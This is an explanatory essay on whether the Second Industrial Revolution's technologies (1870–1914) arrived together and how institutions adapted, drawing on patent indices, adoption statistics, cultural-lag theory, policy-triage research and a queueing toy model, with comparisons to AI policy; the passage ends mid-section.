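# Clustered technological shocks, 1870 to 1914, and what they reveal about institutional adaptation to AI

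## What changed between 1870 and 1914, and why is it compared with AI?

The years from 1870 to 1914 cover most of what historians call the Second Industrial Revolution, the wave of invention that followed the age of steam engines and cotton mills. Within about two generations, people in North America and western Europe gained cheap steel, electric light, the telephone, synthetic chemicals, the motor car and radio. The period also brought giant firms, crowded cities, new kinds of accident and new monopolies. Legislatures, courts and employers had few rules for any of this and spent decades writing new ones. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now often treat the period as a precedent. The strength of that precedent depends on why those institutions had such trouble.

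In *Lessons for Today from Past Periods of Rapid Technological Change*, a background paper for the United Nations, Vickers and Ziebarth (2019) give the period's usual dates as about 1870 to the First World War. They list major advances in steel, iron, rail, electricity, communications, petroleum, internal combustion engines, rubber and fertiliser. The table below covers only six technologies.

| Technology | Key dates | What it made possible |
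|---|---|---|
| Cheap steel | 1856, Bessemer process; 1879, Thomas–Gilchrist process for ores rich in phosphorus | Durable rails, large ships, tall buildings |
| Electric light and power | 1879, Edison's lamp; 1882, first public power stations in London and New York | Light without flame, electric trams, motors anywhere in a factory |
| Telephone | 1876, Bell's patent; 1878, first commercial exchange | Conversation at a distance |
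| Synthetic chemicals | 1856, Perkin's mauve dye; 1913, first large synthetic ammonia plant | Dyes, drugs and fertiliser without scarce natural materials |
| Internal combustion engine | 1876, Otto's four-stroke engine; 1886, Benz's motor car; 1908, Ford's Model T | Cars, lorries, aircraft |
| Radio | 1896, Marconi's first patent application; 1901, first transatlantic signal | Messages to and from ships at sea |

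Steel and synthetic dyes date from the 1850s but became large industries only later, while radio had barely affected most people's lives by 1914. It is therefore open to question how closely together the six technologies arrived.

In many of the new industries, large producers had lower unit costs. Vickers and Ziebarth give the example of chemical plants, where the cost of capacity depends on surface area and output depends on volume. A vessel twice as large in every dimension has four times the surface and eight times the volume, so it costs roughly half as much per unit of output. Owners who could afford the larger vessel could undersell those who could not, and a few very large firms came to dominate key industries. The encyclopedia article *Industrial Revolution, Second* reports that this changed where people worked. The typical European worker of 1850 worked at home or in a small workshop,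 but by 1914 most worked in large plants or offices. Americans were also leaving farms. Vickers and Ziebarth report that nearly 40 per cent of Americans lived in urban areas in 1900, more than double the share in 1861.

### Four terms

A *general-purpose technology* is a technology with many uses that keeps improving and prompts further inventions in the sectors that adopt it. Electricity is the standard example. Power companies first sold it mainly for lighting. Tram operators, aluminium smelters and factory owners then found other uses, while engineers kept making it cheaper to generate and transmit over long distances. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018), part of an official American survey of science and engineering, defines the term with the same elements, but its examples include the factory system and the discipline of chemical engineering. The term is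 loose enough to cover ways of organising work as well as machines, so little follows from the label alone.

The economic payoff from new technologies does seem to come late. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Kishtainy (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam power brought its gains only after 1830 because the sectors that used it early were a small part of the economy. Electricity also took decades. Vickers and Ziebarth, again drawing on Crafts, date the start of rapid American productivity growth from this period's inventions to the 1920s and 1930s, some forty years after the first power stations. They argue that a new technology is worth little until people have made other investments around it. Factory owners had to rearrange their shop floors before electric motors paid off, and the car needed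 public roads. Some of these investments were legal. Vickers and Ziebarth count zoning codes for new subdivisions as a crucial reason why the car could contribute to the growth of suburbs, so new rules could make a technology useful as well as limit its harm.

An *institution* here means a lasting set of rules or an organisation that applies them, such as a law, a court, a public agency or a firm's way of organising work. One institution of the period was negligence liability, the rule that an injured person gets compensation only after showing that the other party was at fault. For example, a railwayman who lost a hand coupling wagons had to prove in court that the company had been careless.

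*Institutional adaptation* is a change in rules or organisations made in response to the effects of a new technology. In 1887 the United States Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act, which created the Interstate Commerce Commission to supervise the railways. It was a regulatory commission, a standing public body with expert staff that oversees an industry, and one of its tasks was to stop railways from giving rebates to favoured shippers. Vickers and Ziebarth distinguish "active" responses like this one from "passive" ones, in which an older policy happens to absorb the shock. Their example of a passive response is England's Old Poor Law, a system of local relief that grew out of bad harvests in the 1590s and two centuries later was supporting people hurt by industrial change. Only active responses count as adaptation here, because in passive ones nobody changes a rule.

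The *adaptation lag* is the time between a technology's first commercial use and a working institutional response to it. American railways began to carry paying traffic around 1830. Massachusetts set up a railway commission in 1869, Congress created a federal one in 1887, and the Hepburn Act of 1906 gave the federal commission the power to set rates. The lag is about 39, 57 or 76 years, depending on which of these a historian counts as the first working response. Any claim that institutions were slow, in that period or this one, depends on a similar choice.

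### The starting point around 1870

Governments were small by present standards. Public spending in 1870 was 10.0 per cent of national output in Germany, 9.4 per cent in Britain and 7.3 per cent in the United States, according to figures that the London think tank IEA (2017) took from economists Vito Tanzi and Ludger Schuknecht. By 2015 the shares were 44.0 per cent in Germany, 43.2 per cent in Britain and 37.8 per cent in the United States.

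The civil service was small too. A Vision of Britain's *1911 Census of England and Wales, General Report with Appendices* records 50,485 civil servants in England and Wales in 1881. That was about one for every five hundred inhabitants, and the count included most post office workers. In the United States, politicians gave most federal jobs to supporters as rewards until Congress began to restrict the practice in 1883.

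*The Growth of Government Expenditure over the Past 150 Years* (Schuknecht, 2020) links low government spending partly to the prevailing view that government should involve itself in the economy as little as possible. *The Size of Government* (Afonso, Schuknecht and Tanzi, 2020) describes two camps. Believers in laissez-faire held that a free market would raise living standards over the long run and that anyone willing to work would find a job at a living income, so the state had little to do beyond protecting property and the freedom to trade. In the 1850s Francesco Ferrara, then Italy's leading economist, held this view so strongly that he called an American import duty "a sin as grave as that of slavery". Socialists wanted a much larger state that looked after workers and the distribution of income. People who owned wealth tended towards laissez-faire, and many workers towards socialism.

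Spending is only a rough guide to what a state does. A law that makes employers pay for injuries, or forbids a railway to favour one customer, costs the treasury very little. American public spending was only 7.5 per cent of output in 1913, almost the same share as in 1870, yet Congress and the state legislatures had added a layer of regulation in between. In 1870 they had lacked agencies, and the habit of using them, more than money.

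Judges were mostly responsible for restraining business in the United States. *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) describes a country in which courts decided who was liable for industrial accidents, whether a railway could give rebates to favoured shippers, and what happened when food or medicine proved unsafe. Regulatory agencies hardly existed, and supreme courts regularly struck down early attempts at regulation as violations of freedom of contract. Some historians find this account too stark, since states and towns had long licensed trades and policed nuisances, but it is broadly right for large industrial firms.

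A court of this kind acts only after the harm, when someone who can afford to sue complains, and it can be very protective of the defendant. In *Ryan v. New York Central Railroad* (1866), a railway had started a fire that spread from house to house, and New York's highest court held the company liable only for the nearest house. The judges reasoned that no prudence could guard against a wider liability and no private fortune could meet it. They chose this rule for a new technology with the railway's survival in mind.

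Britain had gone further with labour law than the other two countries. Since the 1830s and 1840s Parliament had limited the hours of children and women in textile mills and paid inspectors to enforce the limits. But until 1875 a worker who broke an employment contract committed a crime under the Master and Servant laws. Vickers and Ziebarth report research by Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman, who found that prosecutions rose when the textile, iron and coal industries boomed, when workers had the most reason to leave for higher pay. After Parliament abolished the offence, wages rose in the counties where prosecution had been common. Britain in 1870 therefore had a capable state, but much of that capability served employers.

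Germany became a single country only in 1871. Its member states, Prussia above all, already had the trained career officials that the United States lacked, and a trade code of 1869 barred children under twelve from regular factory work. Germany had no national insurance against accidents, sickness or old age. Socialism was spreading faster there than in the other two countries, and Afonso and colleagues link Chancellor Otto von Bismarck's pension reforms later in the century to its influence.

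### The Gilded Age and the Progressive Era

The *Gilded Age* is the period between the end of the American Civil War in 1865 and the reforms of the turn of the century. The name, from an 1873 novel by Mark Twain and Charles Dudley Warner, suggests a thin layer of gold over something cheaper. Great fortunes and open corruption went together. Glaeser and Shleifer retell the fight between Cornelius Vanderbilt and Jay Gould for control of the Erie Railroad, in which each man acquired his own judges and legislators. It ended when Gould paid larger bribes to more members of the New York legislature than Vanderbilt did. Many of Glaeser and Shleifer's stories come from journalists and reformers who were campaigning against the people they described, so the details deserve some caution. There is little doubt, though, that railways had more resources than the people who sued them.

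The *Progressive Era* was the period of reform that followed. Glaeser and Shleifer date it from the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 to American entry into the First World War in 1917, though they add that regulation grew substantially only after 1900, under Presidents Theodore Roosevelt and Woodrow Wilson. Reformers shifted oversight of railway pricing, competition, and food and drug safety from the courts towards agencies. They also won political reforms, including the direct election of senators and local referendums. Britain and Germany passed large reforms in the same decades, but historians do not use the American names for them.

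### Why people compare the period with AI

Economists make the comparison mainly because they class AI with electricity. Vickers and Ziebarth wrote in 2019 that AI might become a general-purpose technology. By the end of 2025, Kishtainy thought AI was probably both a general-purpose technology and a new "method of invention", a tool for making further discoveries. If so, the history of electricity offers some guidance on how long the effects take, who gains first and what else has to change.

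OpenAI and Pope Leo XIV have also drawn on this history. OpenAI's policy paper *AI in America* (2025) likens AI to the arrival of the car. A 2026 OpenAI paper, quoted at length in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, credits the Progressive Era and the New Deal of the 1930s with adapting the social contract to an industrial world. Leo XIV (2026), in *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV*, spoke of "a transformation of similar magnitude" to the industrial change that Pope Leo XIII had addressed in 1891.

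Governments today start from a quite different position than they did in 1870. They spend several times the share of national output that they spent then, and they already have regulators, labour laws and social insurance. Kishtainy similarly points out that governments now have tools for steering technology that early nineteenth-century governments lacked. The period from 1870 to 1914 also brought a group of technologies, whereas people usually speak of AI as one.

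The phrase "rapid technological change" conflates two things. *Simultaneity* means that several technologies need an institutional response in the same years. *Pace* means how fast any one technology spreads or improves.

A legislature facing six slow technologies at once would need different help from one facing a single fast technology. Possibly neither the number of technologies nor their speed was the main problem. Glaeser and Shleifer argue that the courts failed because large companies had the wealth and political power to subvert them. Their argument would hold even if the railway had been the century's only new technology. Little research directly tests whether it mattered that the technologies arrived together, so much of the case for or against that idea rests on inference from studies designed to answer other questions.

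## Did the technologies really arrive together?

Whether lawmakers between 1870 and 1914 faced several technologies at once depends on which date counts as a technology's arrival. It could be when an inventor gets it to work, when a firm begins to sell it, or when most of the people who could use it do. Decades can separate these events, and each affects institutions differently. Patenting a motor car causes no injuries, but a few hundred cars on the road may be enough to start an argument about speed limits, and a few million will lead to many injury claims.

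| Technology | Invention | First commercial use | Common use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap steel | 1856 | About 1860 | 1880s, for rails |
| Electric light and power | 1879, for the lamp | 1882 | 1920s |
| Telephone | 1876 | 1878 | About 1940 in homes, earlier in business |
| Synthetic chemicals | 1856, for dyes | Late 1850s | 1880s for dyes, after 1945 for ammonia fertiliser |
| Internal combustion engine | 1876 | Late 1880s, for cars | 1920s, for cars |
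| Radio | 1896 | About 1900, for ships | 1930s |

The dates of common use are rough judgements and mostly describe the United States, but the contrast with the dates of invention is still large. The telephone, the four-stroke engine and Edison's lamp all appeared between 1876 and 1879, while the six technologies came into common use at different times from the 1880s to the years after the Second World War.

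### The case for a cluster

The economist Robert Gordon makes the boldest claim that the technologies arrived together. In *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012), he dates the inventions that did most to raise living standards to 1870–1900. The three he treats as central are electricity, the internal combustion engine, and running water with indoor plumbing. He dates electric light and a workable internal combustion engine to within three months of each other in late 1879.

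Gordon's evidence that these inventions mattered more than others comes from productivity. American output per hour grew by about 0.7 per cent a year between 1872 and 1891, then by 2.3 per cent a year until 1972, then by 1.4 per cent a year until 1996. Gordon attributes the eight decades of fast growth to a single burst of invention that people gradually put to use, and argues that growth slowed once they had applied the main ideas.

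The years from 1870 to 1900 saw a good deal of invention, but the burst looks less sudden once some of Gordon's dates are corrected. He assigns the telephone to the 1880s, but Bell patented it in 1876. The three-month coincidence depends on counting the engine Karl Benz got running at the end of 1879, though Nikolaus Otto had built a four-stroke engine three years earlier. Cities had piped water long before 1870, so the tenfold growth in municipal waterworks that Gordon reports between 1870 and 1900 was the spread of an old technology.

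In *Creating the Twentieth Century*, the energy scholar Vaclav Smil (2005) covers a wider period, 1867 to 1914, and finds a sharper peak in the 1880s, which brought the first power stations, electric motors, steam turbines, cars and cheap aluminium. Aeroplanes, tractors, plastics and assembly lines came after 1900. Smil (2020), in *Numbers Don't Lie*, suggests that the 1880s were perhaps the most inventive time in history, and lists everyday things from the decade, including the revolving door, the cash register, antiperspirant and Coca-Cola.

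Smil's list also includes the ballpoint pen, which an American inventor patented in 1888 but manufacturers did not sell in large numbers until the 1940s. It includes Heinrich Hertz's experiments with electromagnetic waves too, which yielded a scientific discovery but no product at the time. Both belong in a history of ideas, but neither required a response from legislatures in the 1880s.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr offers a reason why inventions might have clustered. He argues that earlier inventors often found that something worked without knowing why, so they soon ran out of ways to improve it. As chemists and physicists began to explain why things worked, inventors in several fields could search more deliberately. If Mokyr is right, dyes and dynamos arrived together because they had a common cause. But *Industrial Revolution, Second* cautions against treating the two industrial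 revolutions as more inventive than the half century between them, which produced, for example, the electric telegraph.

All these arguments rest on lists compiled with hindsight. A historian who already believes the 1880s were special will find plenty of examples, and few people have searched the 1840s or 1930s as carefully.

### Counting breakthrough patents

In *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020) looked for a test that relies less on hindsight, using the text of more than nine million American patents from 1840 to 2010. Counting how often later patents cite an earlier one works badly for the nineteenth century because the patent office recorded citations consistently only after 1947. Bell's telephone patent, for example, had received just ten citations by 2018, the first in 1956.

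Their method looks for patents that read unlike earlier patents but like later ones. It has four steps.

First, they give each word or phrase in a patent a weight, which rises with how often the term appears in that patent and falls with how many earlier patents used it. To score a term's rarity, they divide the number of earlier patents by one plus the number that contain the term, then take the natural logarithm. If there were 100,000 earlier patents and nine used a phrase, its rarity score would be log(10,000), or about 9.2. If 9,999 had used it, the score would be log(10), or about 2.3. They count only earlier patents so that a phrase's later popularity doesn't hide its novelty. Nikola Tesla's 1888 patent for a motor was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current", and tens of thousands of later patents repeated it. Counting all patents would give the phrase a low rarity score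 and miss what was new about Tesla's motor.

Second, they compare patents in pairs. Scores range from zero, for two patents with no words in common, to one, for two that use the same words in the same proportions. The median score is below 0.08, so most pairs have little in common.

Third, they add up each patent's similarity to the patents of the following ten years and divide by its similarity to those of the previous five:

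importance = similarity to later patents ÷ similarity to earlier patents

A patent that starts a field closely resembles many later patents but few earlier ones. Elias Howe's 1846 sewing machine patent, for instance, closely resembled sixteen patents from the following five years and none from the preceding five. A patent that joins a busy field resembles both earlier and later patents, so its score is unremarkable.

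Fourth, they adjust the scores for each year's average, because language and scanning quality change over time. They define breakthroughs as the top tenth of all patents, count them by year and divide each year's count by the American population.

The resulting index shows waves from 1870 to 1880, from 1920 to 1935, and from 1985 onwards. Electrical and transport patents contribute most in the 1880s, chemical and electrical patents between the world wars, and computing and communications patents since 1980. The index ends the first wave in 1880, but the electrical breakthroughs continue after that, so the dating is probably accurate only to within a decade or so.

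The method passes some reasonable checks. Kelly and colleagues collected about 250 patents from various lists of historic patents. On average, these ranked above 74 per cent of all patents by their method, but above only 54 per cent by citations. Most of the important telephone patents ranked in the top 1 per cent. But pasteurisation and Morse code both ranked in the bottom fifth, and the ten-year window underrates inventions that took longer to catch on. A surge of patenting within one field can also make its early patents look more influential than they were.

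The index supports Gordon and Smil in showing a wave of important invention early in the period. It fits less well with the idea of six technologies arriving together. Chemical breakthroughs in American patents peaked after 1914, with plastics such as nylon and PVC. The index also measures the amount of important patenting, not the number of separate technologies, so two or three technologies with many important patents could produce a wave by themselves. Kelly and colleagues list thirteen high-scoring patents for the telephone alone, and six of their examples from the 1870s concern electric light.

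### Could the cluster be a matter of chance?

If major innovations arrived independently of one another at a steady average rate, some decades would still have many and others few. Anyone who claims that innovations cluster therefore has to show more bunching than chance would produce.

The standard benchmark is the Poisson distribution. If the average is µ innovations a year, the probability of j in a given year is e^(−µ) × µ^j ÷ j!. With an average of one a year, about 37 per cent of years would have none, 37 per cent would have one, 18 per cent two, and 8 per cent three or more. A stretch of 45 years would contain three or four years with three or more innovations by chance alone, and a historian could easily find an explanation for each.

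If innovations arrived at random at a steady rate, as in a simple Poisson process, the variance of the yearly counts would equal their mean. *Overdispersion* means that the variance is larger, with more years with no innovations and more years with many than this process would produce. Innovations became more frequent over the long run, which can cause overdispersion even without clustering.

Silverberg and Verspagen (2003), in *Breaking the waves*, built a new series of basic innovations from existing lists and tested several definitions of clustering. They found support only for the weakest, overdispersion. Silverberg (2003), in *Long Waves*, explains that the counts of innovations varied more than a Poisson process would predict, even with a curved upward trend in the model. The best-fitting model was a negative binomial, in which the rate of innovation itself varies at random. But the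 clusters did not recur at regular intervals, and a year with many innovations did not make the next year more likely to have many. Silverberg and Verspagen concluded that writers who explain long economic waves by clusters of innovations "have stretched the statistical evidence too far".

Silverberg also objects to how some earlier researchers chose their periods. They divided history into phases and then compared the number of innovations in each. Someone who draws the boundaries after seeing the data may just be picking out a run of years that had many innovations by chance. The same objection applies to Gordon's period of 1870 to 1900 and to Smil's 1880s.

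de Groot and Franses (2005), in *Cycles in basic innovations*, reached a more optimistic conclusion from Silverberg and Verspagen's own data. The series runs from 1764 to 1976, with between zero and eight basic innovations a year. De Groot and Franses kept the Poisson distribution but let its average follow a rising trend plus a set of regular waves. To choose the waves they tried every length from 1 to 66 years, one at a time, and picked the lengths that fitted best: 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. Added together, the five cycles peak in 1883–86, fall to a trough in 1901–04 and peak again in 1934–36.

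The first peak falls almost exactly where Smil would put it, but the statistical case for the cycles is weak. When de Groot and Franses put all five cycles in one model, the 13-year and 34-year cycles were not statistically significant (p = 0.11 and p = 0.34). The other three did better, but searching 66 lengths for the best fit and then testing those chosen on the same data makes any result look stronger than it is. A plain Poisson model also tends to overstate significance when counts are overdispersed, and Silverberg and Verspagen had found that these were. In addition, 213 years cover only three and a half 61-year cycles. It seems safer to conclude, as Silverberg and Verspagen do, that the bunching is real but irregular.

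Both studies are limited by their reliance on experts' lists, which count every basic innovation equally, so one that changed every city has the same weight as one that changed a single industry. It is also unclear what counts as one innovation. Silverberg prefers Carlota Perez's idea of interrelated technological systems, such as the group of electrical inventions between the 1870s and 1900. On that view, the lamp, the generator and the motor arrived together because each was of little use without the others.

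The tests measure whether innovations cluster for some systematic reason, so they don't settle whether lawmakers had too much to deal with. A cluster that arose by chance would have given a legislature just as much work. But if clusters are irregular, nobody can use the history to predict when the next one will come.

### When did most people begin to use them?

The number of people using a technology is a better guide to how many disputes and accidents it caused. Most of the available figures are American.

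| | About 1900 | About 1914 | About 1930 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of factory machine power from electric motors | Under 5% (1899) | Over a third | Nearly four-fifths (1929) |
| Share of homes with electricity | 3% (1899) | 16% (1912) | 68% (1929) |
| Telephones per 1,000 people | 18 | About 100 | About 163 (1929) |
| Cars per 1,000 people | 0.1 | 17 | 188 |

Electric motors provided about half of the power that drove factory machinery only around 1920, nearly forty years after the first power stations, according to work by the economic historians Warren Devine and Paul David. The change was slow partly because owners had to rebuild their factories to get the benefit. The number of electricians was also still rising in this period, from 50,717 in 1900 to 120,241 in 1910 and 212,964 in 1920, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*.

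Homes adopted electricity even more slowly. The share with it rose from 35 per cent in 1920 to 68 per cent in 1929, according to Shmoop's *The 1920s Statistics*, a study guide whose numbers fit federal figures for nearby years. Only 9 per cent of farms had electricity in 1929. Farmers adopted cars much faster. Gordon reports that 93 per cent of Iowa farmers owned one by 1926, so a typical farm family there probably had a car well before it had an electric light.

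The Federal Highway Administration's *State Motor Vehicle Registrations, by Years, 1900* (1997) lists 8,000 cars for 1900, 1.66 million for 1914 and 23.0 million for 1930. Brower, Ruggles and Sutch's *Households, by farm-nonfarm residence* lists 16.0 million American households for 1900 and 21.1 million for 1912. There was about one car for every 2,000 households in 1900 and one for every 23 in 1912. The number of cars grew very fast in percentage terms before the war, but more than nine-tenths of the increase between 1900 and 1930 came after 1914.

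The telephone spread earlier, mostly through business. PBS's *Telephones* reports 1.35 million American lines in 1900, when most calls were for business, and describes the telephone as ordinary household equipment only by 1940. National averages hide how common telephones were in some cities. *Sweden*, a statistical handbook, gives 264 telephones per 1,000 people in Los Angeles at the start of 1913 and 241 in Stockholm at the end of 1914. No other large European city came close to Stockholm. A city council could face a mature telephone system while the national legislature still represented many people who had never used a telephone. Construction also continued long after the war began. FRED's *Increases in Telephone Wire Mileage for United States* shows that companies added about three times as much wire in 1929 as in 1907, their busiest year before the war.

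Radio had hardly begun as a consumer product by 1914. The first commercial broadcasting station opened in 1920. *Transportation and communication in the United States 1925* puts the Radio Corporation's sales of receiving equipment at $11 million in 1922 and $51 million in 1924. It also reports that the United States had over 61 per cent of the world's telephones in 1925, against 28 per cent for Europe, so the telephone reached most Europeans later than the American figures suggest.

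Some technologies did reach common use before the war. American steelmakers produced less than 100,000 tons in 1870 and over 30 million in 1913. By 1902, street-railway companies had electrified nearly all their track. People in large cities therefore lived with several of the new technologies at once, even if most of their homes still had gas or oil lamps.

The economic effects came later still. Adoption often follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, fastest when about half of the eventual users have the technology, and slow again at the end. Silverberg points out that an innovation has its greatest effect on the economy at that halfway point. In a model by Silverberg and Doris Lehnert, innovation predicted productivity growth 20 to 30 years later and had almost no relation to growth in the same year. Gordon (2018), in *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation*, dates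 the acceleration in American productivity to about 1920, much as Crafts does, and estimates that output per hour grew 2.8 per cent a year from then until 1970.

The inventions seem to have clustered more tightly than their mass use did, although home electricity, the car and broadcast radio all took off in the United States in the 1920s. If the number of technologies in everyday use strained American institutions, the strain should have been worse in the 1920s than in the 1890s. That prediction assumes that problems grow with the number of users, but some problems arise before a technology is widely used. For example, a power company has to get permission to run wires along a street before it can connect its first customer.

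## How would simultaneity strain institutions differently from speed?

Suppose a town council is asked in one year to allow telephone wires, tram tracks and trenches for electric cables. Even if none of these technologies is spreading quickly, the same few councillors have to decide about all of them and may run out of time to consider them properly. Another council has only the motor car to deal with, but the number of cars in town doubles every year. That council may give the matter its full attention and still find that many people were hurt in the months it took to decide.

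Writers who lived through the period complained of both kinds of trouble and often ran them together.

### Change that outruns the rules

In *Drift and Mastery* (1914), the American journalist Walter Lippmann wrote that people had changed their surroundings faster than they knew how to change themselves. He wanted them to replace "drift" with deliberate, scientific management of their affairs. He also complained that Americans were not used to a complicated civilisation, which is a different problem from speed, since a society can become complicated slowly.

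In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn defined the idea more exactly and called it *cultural lag*. In his account, material things, such as machines and houses, usually change before the customs, laws and organisations through which people adjust to them. The lag runs from when an old custom stops fitting until a better one replaces it. Cultural lag therefore starts later than the adaptation lag, which starts at a technology's first commercial use.

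One of Ogburn's examples was forestry. When the United States had few people and plenty of trees, cutting freely made sense. By about 1875 railways, cities and factories had changed that, but he could find no serious conservation policy before 1904 or so, and he put the lag at a quarter of a century or more. His most detailed case was compensation for injured workers.

The starting date of a lag is the weak point, because it depends on a judgement about when people should have acted. Ogburn admitted that he could not date the start or the end of the forestry lag exactly. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a history of the concept, argues that it stayed popular despite such criticism because it let social scientists take sides on public questions while appearing impartial.

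Cultural lag also describes a delay without showing that speed caused it. Ogburn listed several causes that would delay the response to a slow technology just as much. Sometimes nobody had thought of a remedy. Most state legislatures met only every two years, often for short sessions. The people who needed a reform were often not the ones who would have to pay for it.

In *The Great Transformation* (1944), the economic historian Karl Polanyi gave more weight to speed. He used the example of the enclosures, in which English landowners fenced off open fields and common land, often to graze sheep, and drove out the villagers who had lived from it. The Crown resisted from the 1490s to the 1640s. Later historians called its policy a failure because enclosure went ahead anyway. Polanyi replied that slowing a change can be worthwhile even if nobody can stop it, because people who lose their living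 need time to find another. He thought the rate of change mattered relative to the rate of adjustment, so a government could help either by slowing the change or by helping people adjust sooner.

The principle is sensible, but Polanyi's evidence for it is thin. He credits the Crown with saving England from grave damage, yet he never measures how much it slowed enclosure, and he concedes that the laws against enclosure did not seem to obstruct landowners seriously. Landowners had their own servants sworn onto juries, and a lord could sometimes escape a penalty by ploughing a single furrow across a field of grass. This sounds more like a government that could not make powerful people obey than one that was too slow.

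### Too many problems at once

The philosopher John Dewey came closer to a theory of simultaneity in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927). He was answering Lippmann, who by then doubted that ordinary voters could judge public questions at all. Dewey defined "a public" as the people affected by others' dealings seriously enough to need an organised way to respond. The farmers who depended on a railway's freight rates were one example. He argued that modern industry had created too many of these publics, which overlapped and had little to hold them together. People could feel the effects of a distant decision without working out who else it affected or what to ask for.

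Old political principles were little help. Emptywheel's *Finding the Public in a Complex Society* (2021), a commentary on Dewey's book, highlights his example of farmers who wanted small government but also fair freight rates, which only a large bureaucracy could secure. Dewey thought voters lost interest as familiar slogans stopped fitting the issues. In his account, public attention is the scarce resource, and it can run short before anyone drafts a bill. But he offered no measurements, and he also blamed the growing number of cheap amusements, so voters' apathy alone would not show that they faced too many issues.

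Simultaneity causes delay only when separate problems compete for a *shared bottleneck*, meaning a court, legislature or pool of experts that many of them must pass through. If telephones and food both need new rules in the same year, the timing hardly matters when each has its own office and staff, but it matters a good deal when both must wait for the same committee.

The economist Carlota Perez thinks that technologies come in groups. In *Second Machine Age or Fifth Technological Revolution?*, Perez (2017) argues that electricity raised productivity only as part of a system that included cheap steel, transcontinental railways, the telegraph and heavy engineering. Each system has its own common sense about how to organise work, which she calls a techno-economic paradigm. In *Technological Revolutions, Paradigm Shifts and Socio-institutional Change*, she suggests that a new paradigm arrives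 every fifty or sixty years and that institutions suited to the old one are slow to change. This mismatch can cause years of poor or irregular growth.

If Perez is right, six technologies may call for one large reform instead of six small ones, so the number of technologies would be a poor guide to how much work institutions faced. She also gives politics a large role. The United States, Germany and Britain had access to much the same technologies. From the 1870s the American and German governments paid for the technical education that the new industries needed, while British universities kept to their traditions and the British government was slow to fund training.

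Silverberg and Verspagen found that innovations cluster irregularly, which is evidence against a fifty- or sixty-year rhythm, though a mismatch between technology and institutions could occur without one. A bigger difficulty is that the mismatch idea is hard to test, because almost any delay before a reform can be called a mismatch afterwards.

### What overloaded agencies do

The best modern evidence on overload comes from political scientists who study *policy accumulation*, the tendency of governments to add new policies without removing old ones. The conclusion to *Triage Bureaucracy* (Knill, Steinebach and Zink, 2025) reports that between 1976 and 2020 the average stock of environmental policies in six countries grew by 662 per cent, and the stock of social policies by 28.3 per cent. The staff and money for carrying them out stayed level or, in many cases, shrank.

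Even so, Knill and his co-authors find *policy triage* inside agencies rather than a general breakdown of government, with officials attending to some duties and delaying or dropping others. In *Bureaucratic Overload and Organizational Policy Triage*, they describe several ways of choosing. An agency worried about efficiency may do the simple tasks first, one that fears legal challenges may serve older policies before newer ones, and one that answers closely to politicians may put newer policies first. In *Administrative overload and policy triage*, Kaplaner, Knill and Steinebach (2025) study this last pattern, the shift of resources from old policies to new ones, through the introduction of the Acid Rain Program in the United States.

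A historian who looks only at the dates of new laws may miss institutional overload. A legislature could pass a railway act and a food act in the same year, and an overworked inspectorate might then enforce neither properly.

Overload also varies with how governments organise themselves. *Bureaucratic Quality and the Gap between Implementation Burden and Administrative Capacities* (Fernández-i-Marín, Knill and colleagues, 2023) compared 21 rich countries from 1976 to 2018. The gap between duties and resources was smaller where policy designers bore some of the cost of implementation and where the officials who carried out policies had a say in their design. Knill and colleagues give the example of Denmark's environmental agency, whose procedures require policymakers to check that a new rule is feasible before they adopt it. Politicians who can blame an agency for failure have little reason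 to pay for more staff.

This research supports the idea that too many duties can weaken an institution, but it doesn't directly test whether too many technologies can. The policies accumulated over more than forty years, and many had nothing to do with new machines. The agencies also already existed, whereas for much of the period from 1870 to 1914 the bottleneck would have been a court or a legislature, which can't leave its least urgent work undone in quite the way an inspectorate can.

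### A toy model of waiting in line

Some arithmetic helps separate the number of problems from their timing. The models in this part and the next are illustrations with invented numbers, not estimates for any real legislature.

Suppose a legislature needs a year to deal with each new technology and can work on only one at a time. If six technologies arrive a year apart, none has to wait. If all six arrive on the same day, the total amount of work is the same, but the last waits five years and the average wait is two and a half years.

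Kingman's approximation, which the British mathematician John Kingman published in 1961, extends this to problems that keep arriving at irregular intervals:

average wait = [r ÷ (1 − r)] × [(a + s) ÷ 2] × t

Here r is the share of the legislature's capacity in use, and t is the average time it takes to handle one problem. The irregularity of the gaps between arrivals is a, and that of handling times is s. Both are squared coefficients of variation (the variance divided by the square of the average). Evenly spaced arrivals give a = 0, and random arrivals at a steady rate (a Poisson process) give a = 1. Higher values mean bursts separated by long quiet spells.

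With t at one year and s at 1, the results are as follows.

| Case | r | a | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random arrivals | 0.8 | 1 | 4 years |
| The same number of problems, in bursts | 0.8 | 4 | 10 years |
| More problems, still at random | 0.9 | 1 | 9 years |
| More problems, in bursts | 0.9 | 4 | 22.5 years |

At r = 0.8 a new problem arrives every fifteen months on average, and at r = 0.9 about every thirteen. That small change more than doubles the wait, because a legislature with little spare time takes very long to catch up after a busy spell. Bunching the same number of problems together has a similar effect. People who say that too many technologies arrived at once could mean either a higher rate or bunching, and the remedies differ somewhat, because a government that expects bursts needs capacity that will sit idle in quiet years.

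Extra capacity greatly shortens waits in this model. If the legislature learned to handle each problem in six months, r would fall from 0.8 to 0.4, and the wait when problems arrive in bursts would fall from ten years to ten months.

The formula describes one line with one server that takes problems in order, and it assumes that the length of one gap does not help predict the next. It is most accurate when the server is nearly always busy, and it gives a long-run average that may take longer to settle than the 44 years from 1870 to 1914. Real lawmakers work on several bills at once, take urgent ones first, copy laws from abroad and can ignore a problem for good.

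We also do not know what value of a would fit the period. Silverberg and Verspagen found that innovations bunched more than chance would produce, which suggests a value above 1 for inventions. But legislatures respond to accidents, prices and complaints, which depend more on the use of a technology than on its invention, and use was less bunched than invention.

### A toy model of a spreading technology

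How fast any one technology spreads doesn't appear in Kingman's formula. Speed matters because of what happens while people wait.

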